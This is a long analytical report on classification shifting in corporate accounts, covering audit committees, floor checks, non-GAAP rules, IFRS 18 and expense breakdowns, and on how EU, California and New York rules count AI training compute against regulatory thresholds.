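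Shifting could continue even when it is less rewarding because better oversight has two opposing effects, according to economic models that Joo and Chamberlain cite. It raises the risk of being caught, but it also makes directors trust reported profit more and tie pay to it more closely, which gives executives a stronger reason to manipulate it. Independent directors may also know too little about the business to recognize an ordinary cost. And since the researchers cannot observe shifted costs directly, errors in their estimate could hide a real reduction in shifting.

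### Audit committees in Britain and Germany

Qualities other than independence might also help directors question a label. *Audit Quality and Classification Shifting* (Usman, Nwachukwu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the link between non-recurring items and unexpected core earnings changed with each of four features of the audit committee, namely its size, how often it met, its share of women and its share of members with financial expertise. The sample covered 1,270 company-years in the United Kingdom and 840 in Germany between 2010 and 2019, and excluded financial companies.

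| Feature of the audit committee | Shifting in the United Kingdom | Shifting in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| More members with financial expertise | Less | Less |
| More women | Less | Less |
| More meetings | Less | No clear effect |
| More members | No clear effect | More |

The effect of financial expertise is the easiest to explain, because a member who understands accounts is better able to ask why advertising appears among merger costs. The British result also agrees with Zalata and Roberts's earlier study of companies from 2008 to 2010, which found less shifting where committees had more expertise and met more often. Usman and colleagues suggest that women may be more cautious or more attentive to ethics, but their regressions do not test this. Companies that appoint more women may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, although the results held up in several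 further tests.

The evidence on committee size is mixed. Usman, Ezeani and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of audit characteristics, audit fees on classification shifting*, studied 130 listed German companies over the same ten years and found that size had no influence. Because the two studies disagree despite covering similar companies in the same country and decade, a regulator should not base a rule on either result.

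The comparison between countries also needs caution. Non-recurring items averaged 12 percent of sales in Germany and 8 percent in the United Kingdom, which Usman and colleagues take as a sign that German companies shift more. But large non-recurring items may be genuine. They also counted the whole difference between core earnings and final profit as non-recurring, and that difference would normally include interest and tax.

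### Unannounced visits and consistent treatment

Most of these checks happen after the company has recorded its costs. American defense auditors also check labels while the work is going on, so their methods are the closest existing equivalent to checking how a developer labels a computing job.

The US government pays for some defense work at a fixed price and reimburses the cost of other work. Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours, at $80 an hour, on a fixed-price project that is already over budget. If the company charges those hours to a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays another $8,000 for work it did not receive under that contract. The company's total wage bill is the same, so an auditor who checks only that total will find nothing wrong.

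The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits defense contractors, uses unannounced floor checks to look for misclassified labor costs. Auditors visit a sample of employees at work, confirm that each person exists and is present, ask what the person is working on, and compare the answer with the project on the timesheet. They can then trace the hours through payroll records to the contract that the company billed.

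A floor check gives the auditor evidence from outside the department that chose the label, evidence that DXC's assistant controller lacked. The employee being questioned also has little time to prepare an answer, unlike a manager who writes a memo for the audit committee months later.

Observation works best when the task itself shows which project it belongs to. An auditor who watches an engineer test an alloy, for example, would not learn the purpose of the test without the work order or an explanation from someone else. A visit also covers only one moment, so a company that can predict visits could label costs correctly on those days and wrongly at other times.

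Cost Accounting Standard 402 also requires defense contractors to classify costs consistently. If costs have the same purpose and arise in similar circumstances, a company must treat them all as direct costs, which it charges to one contract, or all as indirect costs, which it spreads over many. Otherwise it could charge a contract directly for one cost and then charge that contract a share of the same kind of cost from other work.

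In one of the standard's examples, a company spreads the cost of a general firefighting force over all its contracts. A new contract involves highly flammable materials and needs three more firefighters on constant duty. The company may charge those three directly to the new contract and also charge it a share of the general force, but only if its stated accounting practices show that the two groups serve different purposes and that it normally treats them this way. Large contractors must describe such practices to the government in writing, so an auditor can compare a charge with a description the company gave before the dispute.

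Comparison with past treatment also helped expose WorldCom's line costs. A consistency rule makes it harder to change a label after learning that a total is inconvenient. It does little about a label that has always been wrong. A company can also argue that circumstances have changed, as SafeNet might have done after each acquisition.

### What has been tested

Researchers do not seem to have measured how much mischarging floor checks prevent, or whether Cost Accounting Standard 402 makes labels more accurate. Cases against contractors for mischarged labor do not show how well floor checks work, because a case may begin with a whistleblower instead, and nobody knows how many mischarges the threat of a check deterred. A fair test would randomly vary how often similar contractors are checked, then compare the errors found by a later, more thorough audit.

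The evidence for the other procedures differs in strength:

| Procedure | Evidence that it reduces misclassification |
|---|---|
| Judging small errors by their circumstances | Prescribed in SAB 99 and ISA 450; the survey shows how auditors decide, not whether the rules work |
| Using a large accounting firm | Mixed: no clear effect in Abernathy and colleagues' study |
| Changing the auditor | Large differences in Joo and Chamberlain's study, but companies usually choose when to change |
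| Making directors independent | No clear effect on shifting; better evidence that executives gain less from it |
| Putting financial experts on the audit committee | Less shifting in both countries studied, but no experiment |
| Floor checks and consistent treatment | Prescribed, with no measured effect |

The practical case for floor checks is still strong because they produce evidence about the work itself, which was not observable in any of the statistical studies. The studies of boards and auditors are quantitative, but their results depend on an estimate of shifting that can change sign with the model. In Joo and Chamberlain's full sample, McVay's model gave 26 cents of unexpected core earnings per dollar of special items, while Fan and colleagues' model gave minus 8 cents.

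## What disclosure rules changed

SafeNet's auditor could challenge the company's integration costs because it had access to the records behind them. Investors can't see such records, so disclosure rules change what a company must publish. Rule makers have used three tools. A reconciliation lists every item that separates an official profit figure from the company's own. A fixed definition limits what a company may call a cost or leave out of a subtotal. A breakdown shows how much of each line is pay, depreciation or some other kind of cost. Companies have had to publish reconciliations since 2003, while the broadest rules on subtotals and breakdowns take effect only in 2027, so there is much better evidence on the effects of reconciliations.

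### Regulation G

During the 1990s a growing number of American companies published non-GAAP profit figures, and each could choose what to leave out. The SEC warned in December 2001 that such figures could mislead investors. In January 2002 it brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, which had left a one-time charge out of its adjusted profit but kept a one-time gain in. The company's shares fell roughly 10 percent that day, after adjusting for market movement.

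In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress then told the SEC to write rules. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) adopted Regulation G, which took effect on March 28, 2003. It requires a public company that publishes a non-GAAP figure to also publish the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation between the two. It also bans misleading non-GAAP figures. Companies must also send their earnings releases to the SEC, and a companion rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, requires them to give the GAAP figure at least equal prominence.

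The invented company that moved $20 million of overheads into a restructuring charge could comply easily. Leaving out the tax effect, its reconciliation would look like this:

| Million dollars | Correct accounts | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 70 | 70 |
| Add back: restructuring charge | 50 | 70 |
| **Adjusted profit** | **120** | **140** |

Both columns add up, but the second gives no sign that $20 million of the charge was ordinary overheads. If the company had excluded the $20 million from its adjusted profit without relabeling it, the reconciliation would include a line for office costs.

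Regulation G should therefore discourage companies from openly excluding ordinary costs, but do little about costs already hidden in special items. It might even encourage companies to hide more costs there.

### Exclusions before and after the SEC stepped in

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, tested this on 104,954 company-quarters (one company's accounts for one quarter) from April 1998 to September 2004. They compared the 13 quarters before mid-2001, when the SEC began publicly criticizing non-GAAP figures, with the 13 quarters after.

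The researchers used the earnings per share recorded in I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts, instead of collecting press releases. I/B/E/S usually starts from the company's own figure. The amount excluded is the difference between the I/B/E/S figure and official earnings. The researchers split this amount into special items and "other exclusions", such as research costs that the company chose to leave out. If official earnings are 20 cents per share, the I/B/E/S figure is 25 cents and special items are 3 cents, then other exclusions are 2 cents.

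A cost that really is a one-off should tell investors nothing about next year. The researchers therefore checked how well exclusions predicted later profit:

operating income over the next four quarters = *a* + *b*₁ (non-GAAP earnings) + *b*₂ (exclusions) + *b*₃ (after mid-2001) + *b*₄ (exclusions, if after mid-2001) + controls + residual

The controls included sales growth, size, age and whether the company made a loss. A negative *b*₂ means that some of the excluded costs come back, and a *b*₂ of zero means that none do. The estimates were −0.55 for *b*₂ and +0.31 for *b*₄, so before the SEC intervened, each dollar excluded was followed by 55 cents of costs over the next year, and afterward by 24 cents.

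| Change in later operating income per dollar excluded | Before mid-2001 | After mid-2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All exclusions | −55 cents | −24 cents |
| Other exclusions | −173 cents | −107 cents |
| Special items | +56 cents | +27 cents |
| Special items, with controls from an earlier study | +3 cents | −20 cents |

Other exclusions improved a great deal, though they still included many recurring costs. Special items got worse. The figures in the third row are positive, which is plausible because a company that closes a plant often has lower costs the next year. Their level depends heavily on the controls, as the last row shows, but the deterioration is similar with either set, at 29 and 23 cents.

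The researchers also found that after mid-2001, special items were worst at companies that had cut back on other exclusions. This is what one would expect if managers moved the same recurring costs from other exclusions, where the reconciliation exposed them, to special items, where it did not. A general worsening of special items, for instance because of the 2001 recession, would not obviously be concentrated in those companies.

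The improvement in total exclusions is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Among companies with data for at least 22 of the 26 quarters, it was only 7 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Much of the overall gain may therefore have come from changes in which companies were in the sample. Kolev and colleagues found 28 companies that had used non-GAAP figures in more than half of the earlier quarters and in none of the later ones. Before these companies stopped, each dollar they excluded was followed by $1.71 of costs over the next year.

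A sample of the 28 companies' old press releases gives some idea of why they stopped. The researchers could reconcile the non-GAAP figure to GAAP in 55 percent of these releases, against 71 percent for similar companies that had not stopped. The 28 were also more likely to leave out recurring charges such as the amortization of goodwill, but about equally likely to leave out restructuring charges. Having to publish a reconciliation seems to have deterred some of the companies with the most to hide, although 28 is a small number.

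Kolev and colleagues repeated their tests on the preceding 26 quarters, from 1991 to 1998, and found no similar changes, so a long-term trend is an unlikely explanation. Dropping 2001 and 2002 from the main sample made little difference. The results also held without the companies that had goodwill. The researchers checked this because American companies stopped amortizing goodwill every year in 2002, which removed a common recurring exclusion and could have explained the improvement.

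The effects of Regulation G could not be separated from those of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, which changed audit committees and required executives to certify their companies' accounts at about the same time. Analysts may also have become better at spotting recurring costs once they had reconciliations. That could explain why other exclusions improved, but not why special items got worse.

### A study that disagrees about special items

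Bond, Czernkowski and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion about special items. A working version of their article, *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation*, covers 2000 to 2012, excluding the crisis year of 2008. It uses 28,790 company-quarters to test Regulation G and 49,844 to test the SEC's 2010 staff guidance. The method is close to that of Kolev and colleagues.

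Bond and colleagues consider an exclusion good if its weight in predicting later earnings is close to zero. By that standard, total exclusions improved after both changes. Their weight moved from −1.28 to −1.03 after Regulation G, and from −1.10 to −0.97 after the 2010 guidance. The weight on special items moved further from zero both times, from −2.09 to +3.92 after Regulation G and from −3.47 to +5.82 after the 2010 guidance, although Bond and colleagues concluded that special items improved too.

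Bond and colleagues' data also look unusual. In their Regulation G sample, non-GAAP earnings had a correlation of only 0.08 with operating earnings over the following year, while Kolev and colleagues found 0.78. They acknowledge that their figure is inconsistent with earlier research. Their result is therefore a weak reason to doubt that special items deteriorated.

Other research from the same years is divided. Nagar and Sen found more classification shifting after 2001, which fits Kolev and colleagues' findings, but Joo and Chamberlain saw signs of a decline after 2002. The evidence is fairly good that scrutiny and reconciliation reduced the open exclusion of ordinary costs, and moderate that companies moved some of those costs into special items instead.

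### What the SEC staff count as normal and recurring

A reconciliation shows what a company left out, but not whether the omission was justified. Item 10(e) goes a little further by barring a company from removing a charge from a performance measure as "non-recurring, infrequent or unusual" if it had a similar charge in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two. Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten years out of twelve, so it would have failed that test repeatedly.

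The SEC's staff publish questions and answers on how they apply these rules. The answers are not binding, but companies usually follow them. The first set, from 2003, strictly limited when companies could exclude anything that might recur. Some companies stopped publishing non-GAAP figures, so investors may have lost useful information. In January 2010 the staff replaced those answers with more flexible ones. The two-year test now applies only to how a company describes a charge. Kodak could not call its losses non-recurring, but it could still leave them out under a heading such as "restructuring".

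Groupon, an online discount company, showed the limits of this approach when it prepared to sell shares in 2011. It promoted a profit measure that left out much of its marketing spending, although it depended on that marketing to win subscribers. It dropped the measure from its offering documents after criticism.

In May 2016 the SEC staff tightened their guidance again, warning that a measure could be misleading if it excludes "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses" needed to run the business (SEC, 2016). Under other answers from that year, a company that excludes a charge but did not exclude similar charges in earlier years must disclose and explain the change, and may have to recalculate earlier figures. A company may also mislead investors by removing one-time losses but keeping one-time gains, as Trump Hotels had done.

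The latest version, the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), includes several answers that the staff added or revised in December 2022:

| Question | The staff's answer |
|---|---|
| What is a normal expense? | It depends on the company's operations, strategy, industry and regulation |
| What is a recurring expense? | One that occurs "repeatedly or occasionally, including at irregular intervals" |
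| Can a label mislead? | Yes, for instance if a company calls revenue minus some expenses "net revenue" |
| Can a company adjust how it counts revenue? | A measure that departs from GAAP's own methods may be misleading |
| Does full disclosure cure a misleading measure? | Not always, even if the disclosure is extensive and detailed |

The definition of "recurring" is broad and includes expenses that occur occasionally and at irregular intervals, so the costs of closing one plant every four or five years could count. Those costs might still not be normal for the company, and SEC staff decide this case by case. According to Grant Thornton's *CorpFin updates its non-GAAP financial measures guidance*, the staff have said that the 2022 changes do not reflect a new view of non-GAAP measures.

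The last row of the table applies Regulation G's ban on misleading figures. The reconciliation requirement lets investors see how a company calculated a figure and adjust it themselves, but the staff consider some figures too misleading for that. A company can't publish such a figure even with a footnote explaining it, though the staff give no general test for recognizing one.

SEC staff also write to companies whose figures worry them. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms’ Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, found that the letters were more likely to go to companies that had poor GAAP results and emphasized non-GAAP ones. The staff therefore seem to concentrate on companies with a motive to mislead, but they start from published documents, so they would be no better able than an investor to spot a misclassified cost inside a restructuring charge.

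### What happened when the rules were relaxed

If strict rules led companies to shift costs into special items, looser rules should have reduced that shifting. *The Regulation of Non-GAAP Reporting and Earnings Management* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this using the 2010 guidance. The study covered 29,494 company-years from 2007 to 2012, and in 5,116 of them the company had published non-GAAP earnings per share in its press releases. The other companies served as a comparison group because the new guidance should not have affected them directly.

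They first estimated, separately for each industry and year, how large each company's special items should have been, given facts such as falling sales, a merger, staff cuts or a discontinued business. They counted any amount above the estimate as an "opportunistic" special item. If a company's special items were below the estimate, they set the opportunistic amount to zero.

Before 2010, opportunistic special items were 0.013 larger at companies that published non-GAAP figures than at companies that didn't. The average for all companies was 0.017. After 2010 the gap shrank by 0.006, or nearly half, mainly because of changes at companies with GAAP losses. Companies that published non-GAAP figures also became less likely to use these special items to meet analysts' forecasts or beat them by up to three cents per share.

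Chang and colleagues conclude that the looser guidance gave managers less reason to misuse special items, because they could exclude a recurring cost under its own name. They note that an experiment by Guggenmos and colleagues (2022) also suggests that closer attention to non-GAAP figures can lead companies to manage official earnings more aggressively.

The earlier years in the sample include the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when companies wrote off large amounts. Special items would have fallen as the economy recovered, whatever the SEC did. The model makes separate predictions for each industry and year, which removes the effects of the crisis that companies in an industry shared. The results also held up in tests of whether the two groups had been on similar paths before 2010. But the crisis may have hit loss-making companies with non-GAAP figures harder than the model allows. Chang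 and colleagues also accept that the model probably measures opportunistic special items with error.

The evidence on forecasts is mixed. In the working version by Bond and colleagues, companies with exclusions of any kind became somewhat less likely to meet forecasts after 2010, but those with special items became more likely to meet them. According to Chang and colleagues, the published version found that the 2010 guidance did not reduce the use of exclusions to meet forecasts.

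Even if the 2010 guidance reduced hidden shifting, it did not necessarily make non-GAAP figures more accurate. A manager who used to put $20 million of office costs into a restructuring charge could now exclude those costs openly and reach the same adjusted profit. Investors would be better off only because they could see the $20 million exclusion and disagree with it.

The evidence that written definitions reduce misclassification is therefore weak. The best study examines a definition that was loosened, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the stricter wording of 2016 or 2022. Misclassification seems to have increased after Britain moved to looser international standards, which provides some indirect support for the claim.

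### Subtotals that a company cannot define

The SEC's staff define what a company may leave out of its own profit figure, whereas the IASB has defined some of the profit figures. It did so in IFRS 18, a standard on the presentation of financial statements that it issued in April 2024. Companies that use international standards must apply it to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2027, and may apply it earlier.

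Under IFRS 18, companies sort income and expenses into five categories: operating, investing, financing, income tax and discontinued operations. They must show two new subtotals, operating profit and profit before financing and income taxes. The operating category includes everything that does not belong in another category, so a company cannot take a cost out of operating profit by calling it unusual.

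If the invented company followed IFRS 18, its restructuring charge would reduce operating profit like any other operating cost:

| Million dollars | Correct accounts | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit under IFRS 18 | 100 | 100 |
| Management's own "profit before restructuring" | 150 | 170 |

Moving $20 million of overheads into the restructuring charge no longer affects the official subtotal. The second row still improves, because IFRS 18 lets companies publish their own measures. If analysts keep forecasting profit before restructuring instead of the official subtotal, the manager has the same reason to shift costs as before.

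IFRS 18 also brings many of management's own measures into the audited accounts. If a company uses its own subtotal of income and expenses in public statements to describe its overall performance, it must normally explain in a note why the measure is useful and how the company calculates it. The company must also reconcile the measure to the closest official subtotal and show the tax effect of each reconciling item. If it changes the calculation, it must explain why and show the effect.

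An audited note could have made a difference at SafeNet, where the auditor's opinion did not cover non-GAAP profit. The auditor would have had to check that figure too. However, a company may define its own measure as it likes if it describes the measure clearly, so the auditor could object to advertising costs labeled as integration costs but not to a measure that openly excluded advertising.

The IASB also considered defining unusual income and expenses, roughly as items unlikely to recur for several years, but dropped the proposal before issuing IFRS 18. International standards therefore still have no general definition of the label that companies have used most often for classification shifting.

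### Breaking each line down by kind of cost

American companies have usually grouped costs on the income statement by purpose, such as restructuring, and given little detail about type, such as pay or depreciation. The type of a cost is much harder to misstate than its purpose because payroll records and asset registers provide evidence of it.

ASU 2024-03, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in November 2024, requires public companies to break down each relevant expense line in the notes. They must show the amounts of inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation, and amortization of intangible assets, with a further category for oil and gas companies. They must also describe the remainder in words and disclose their total selling expenses. The standard does not change which line a cost belongs on. As issued, it applies to annual accounts for years beginning after December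 15, 2026, and to quarterly accounts in years beginning after December 15, 2027.

Suppose that the $20 million consisted of ordinary salaries. The note might then contain these figures, which are invented like the rest of the example:

| Million dollars | Correct accounts | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrative expenses** | **250** | **230** |
| Employee pay | 150 | 130 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 |
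| Other | 80 | 80 |
| **Restructuring charge** | **50** | **70** |
| Employee pay | 15 | 35 |
| Other | 35 | 35 |

In the second column, half of the restructuring charge is pay. An analyst who knows that the company dismissed only a few hundred people can ask what the $35 million was for and see that administrative pay fell $20 million from a year earlier for no obvious reason. Researchers used the same logic to detect relabeling in the Chinese tax records.

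Similarly, IFRS 18 will require international companies that group operating costs by purpose to show how much depreciation, amortization, employee pay, impairment and inventory write-down each line includes.

Companies that report on a calendar year will normally publish their first annual accounts under either standard in early 2028, so it is too early to compare accounts from before and after the rules became compulsory. The closest evidence comes from recent doctoral research on American companies that already differ in how much detail they publish. Companies with more detailed income statements shifted fewer costs into special items, as did companies whose line items were easier to compare with their competitors'. The link was stronger where managers' interests differed more from investors', and weaker where the audit was complex. More detail did little to reduce shifting into discontinued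 operations.

The same research found less shifting at companies with a multiple-step income statement, which shows subtotals such as gross profit instead of adding up all the expenses at once. About 73 percent of companies use that format. One-off items on the income statement were also less likely to recur than those disclosed only in footnotes, yet the research detected shifting only in the items on the statement. Managers may prefer to hide costs in items that analysts will notice and leave out of their earnings figures, so a more visible line is not necessarily more accurate.

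These associations come from companies that chose how much detail to publish, and a company with nothing to hide may be happier to publish more. The researcher tried to adjust for this, but a compulsory rule will provide a better test because it also covers companies that would rather not comply. Until then, the evidence for breakdowns is suggestive at best.

Expense breakdowns will also miss some of the known cases. SafeNet moved advertising expenses, which are not one of the categories in ASU 2024-03. It would have had to disclose its total selling expenses, but companies define that total themselves. DXC did incur the cost of its data center move but gave a false reason for it, so listing the cost by kind would not have shown that the move was unrelated to the merger. Rented computing power would mostly fall into the remainder that companies describe only in words, whereas a company that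 owns its chips would have to show their depreciation line by line.

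## Which compute the laws count as training

Accounting standards determine which line of the accounts a chip's rent or depreciation belongs on, but not whether its operations count as training a particular model. Laws with compute thresholds need their own rules for that. The European Union has published fairly detailed ones, while California and New York share one short definition that leaves much more to the developer's judgment.

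### The thresholds in late 2026

The amended text of the AI Act in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* keeps the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. The amendments, a package called the Digital Omnibus, became applicable on July 27, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

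The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP to this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the developer bears the burden of proof.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

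New York adopted the same threshold in its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state lets officials extend its law to a capable model below the threshold, so a developer's compute count matters more there than in Europe.

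### What goes into the count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the large first run on general data), fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and synthetic data generation (having a model produce training data).

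Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changes the model's numerical values. The guidelines include examples of what to count and what to leave out. The American definition, by contrast, covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning means scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model toward the better ones.

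| Activity | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, because it changes the model's values | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No mention |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count | No mention |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Need not count | No mention |
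| Training a "teacher" whose outputs train the new model | Need not count | No mention |
| Exploratory research | Need not count if it helps only through what people learn | No mention |
| Failed experiments with synthetic data | Need not count | No mention |
| Failed training runs | No mention; the general rule applies | No mention |
| Evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Need not count if purely diagnostic | No mention |

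The European text counts the compute used to generate data that is later discarded. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

Deciding whether a failed run counts takes judgment. If a hardware fault stops a run and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the finished model inherits the weights in that copy, so the operations that produced them count. If the developer instead abandons the run and starts again with a better method, only what its staff learned carries over. The abandoned run resembles exploratory research, which the developer need not count.

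In California and New York, developers have to judge for themselves whether most of the kinds of compute in the table count as training. For example, the compute used to make synthetic data could be part of the "original training run", because the run could not have happened without the data, or it could be a separate activity. Both readings are plausible, and the statutes list no exclusions that would help choose between them.

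Like ASC 730 on research costs, the European guidelines give a definition and then examples. An auditor can usually recognize a seasonal design change, one of ASC 730's examples, from the work itself, but whether a test was "purely diagnostic" depends on what the developer later did with the results, which may not be clear on the day of the test. The Commission also expects its list of exclusions to change as the technology does.

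### Estimates and their margin of error

Developers may choose how to estimate their compute. The guidelines describe two methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's design:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilization

compute ≈ 6 × number of values in the model × number of tokens in the training data

For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes roughly two operations per value to run the model and four to work out the corrections, which gives the 6.

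Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 60 days at 35 percent utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The hardware method gives about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model has 80 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the design method gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two results are close, but chip records alone do not show which model the chips were training.

The developer must estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining its method. The developer therefore commits to an estimate before it knows the total, unlike a manager who shifts costs. But a developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute and sends the Commission nothing.

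The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. An honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore describe a model that took 11.7 × 10²⁴. In the invented example from the start, the developer moved part of model A's training into research and lowered its count from 11 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴, a difference within the permitted margin. The margin covers uncertainty and does not excuse compute that the developer knowingly left out, but an inspector who saw only the total could not tell an honest error from a deliberate omission.

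According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. How the company labels its experiments can also affect whether it passes that threshold.

### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. Their aims were to make the count hard to manipulate, practical to carry out, and fair to developers who spend compute on safety. None of the three laws follows all seven:

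| Principle | Current rules |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system | The EU exempts teacher models and exploratory research; the states name only training and modification |
| Leave out open resources that already existed | The EU exempts public synthetic data but counts the training of existing models that the new one incorporates |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | The EU exempts purely diagnostic tests but not safety fine-tuning; the states count fine-tuning without exception |
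| Allow reasonable estimates | The EU allows a 30 percent margin; the states have no rule |
| Require itemized reports | The EU asks for one total and a description of the method; the states ask for no figure |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | No cost threshold |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | The EU must update its threshold when necessary; both states require yearly reviews or reports |

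The clearest disagreement with the European rules concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues consider distillation one of the most important gaps in narrow accounting, because the teacher's training contributes to the new model's abilities but is left out of its compute count. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models. The final version exempts the teacher's training but still counts the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data.

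The case for a cost threshold is that cost doesn't always rise with compute. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machines can generate data cheaply using a lot of it. New York's original bill covered only models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The cost test therefore narrowed the bill's coverage, and New York later dropped it. Casper and colleagues wanted either threshold to be enough on its own.

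They also suggested limiting the exemption for open resources. Regulators might still want to count a resource that the developer itself released shortly before starting on a model, for example within six months. The European exemption for public synthetic data has no such limit.

### Synthetic data that several models share

Suppose a developer has an existing model write practice problems with solutions, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It keeps the problems private and trains models A, B and C on them. Model A's own pre-training and fine-tuning took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its total depends on how the developer treats the shared data:

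| Treatment of the shared data | Model A's count, 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Full amount for each model | 11 |
| Divided equally among the three models | 9 |
| Recorded as research | 8 |

Model A exceeds the European threshold only if the full amount is counted. Under the guidelines, a developer should include the compute that generated a model's private training data. They do not provide for dividing that compute among models, so the natural reading is that the full amount counts toward each one. Casper and colleagues' first principle gives the same result, because all of the data was upstream of model A.

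This is also the most sensible result for a law concerned with capabilities. If the developer could divide the compute, training a fourth model on the same problems would lower model A's count without changing model A. Accountants normally divide a shared cost because the parts must add up to what the company spent. Compute counts don't have to add up, so the three models' counts would total 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for work that took 3 × 10²⁴. Anyone comparing those counts with the developer's total compute would need to count the shared compute only once.

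A developer might correctly record the compute used to answer a customer's question as inference in March, then include the answer in a new model's training data in June. Read literally, the European rule for private synthetic data would count that compute toward the new model's total, but the guidelines do not discuss the case. The American laws would let the developer decide whether to count it.

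### Safety tests that feed back into training

Suppose testers spend 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP trying to get model A to help with crimes. If they only measure how often it helps, the test is purely diagnostic and need not count in Europe. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the recorded conversations to make it refuse, the fine-tuning counts because it changes the model's values. The conversations are now private training data, so the compute that generated them probably counts too.

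Casper and colleagues would allow an exemption for work that reduces risk, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. The work must have no side effect on capabilities, and the developer must justify the exemption in an auditable report. If the fine-tuning also taught the model to follow complicated instructions better, the exemption would not apply.

A test can also influence training without supplying any data. If engineers read the results and choose a better training method, the European exemption for "lessons learnt by humans" covers the test. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when software uses the test scores to choose the next batch of training data, because no person has learned anything and the test has contributed to the model's capabilities.

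Counting safety work toward training compute could discourage it. If safety tests counted, a developer at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the European threshold by running another 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of tests, and could avoid the duties by testing less. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to exclude safety work, though they don't measure how developers would respond to counting it.

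An exemption for safety work gives developers an incentive to describe other work as safety work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which researchers call "safetywashing", and rely on auditable justifications to limit it. The European test is whether the work changed the model's parameter values, which is easier to check than the developer's purpose. But it gives a developer near the threshold a small reason to do less safety fine-tuning.

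### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold should act as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, so the count need not measure danger precisely. Evaluations of what a model can do should then determine most of the safety measures it needs. They thought compute suited this role because it is related to capabilities and risk, is easy to measure, can be estimated before training begins, and can be verified by outsiders such as cloud companies. They added that using more compute costs more, so a threshold spares small developers.

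Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less will generally get a less capable model. This is true of real cuts in compute, much as a company that cancels research loses future products, but relabeling lowers the count without changing the model. They value verification by cloud companies because these companies can confirm compute use without seeing a developer's confidential details, but a dispute over labels may be impossible to settle without some of those details.

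All three laws include work after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, which would have avoided many of the borderline cases. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that developers fine-tune a model too many times to measure the compute each time. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and up to 14 percent in the largest case they cited, apart from a small robotics model. Those figures predate developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, so they are a poor guide to current practice.

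The main current complaint about the European threshold is that it is out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, though it had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

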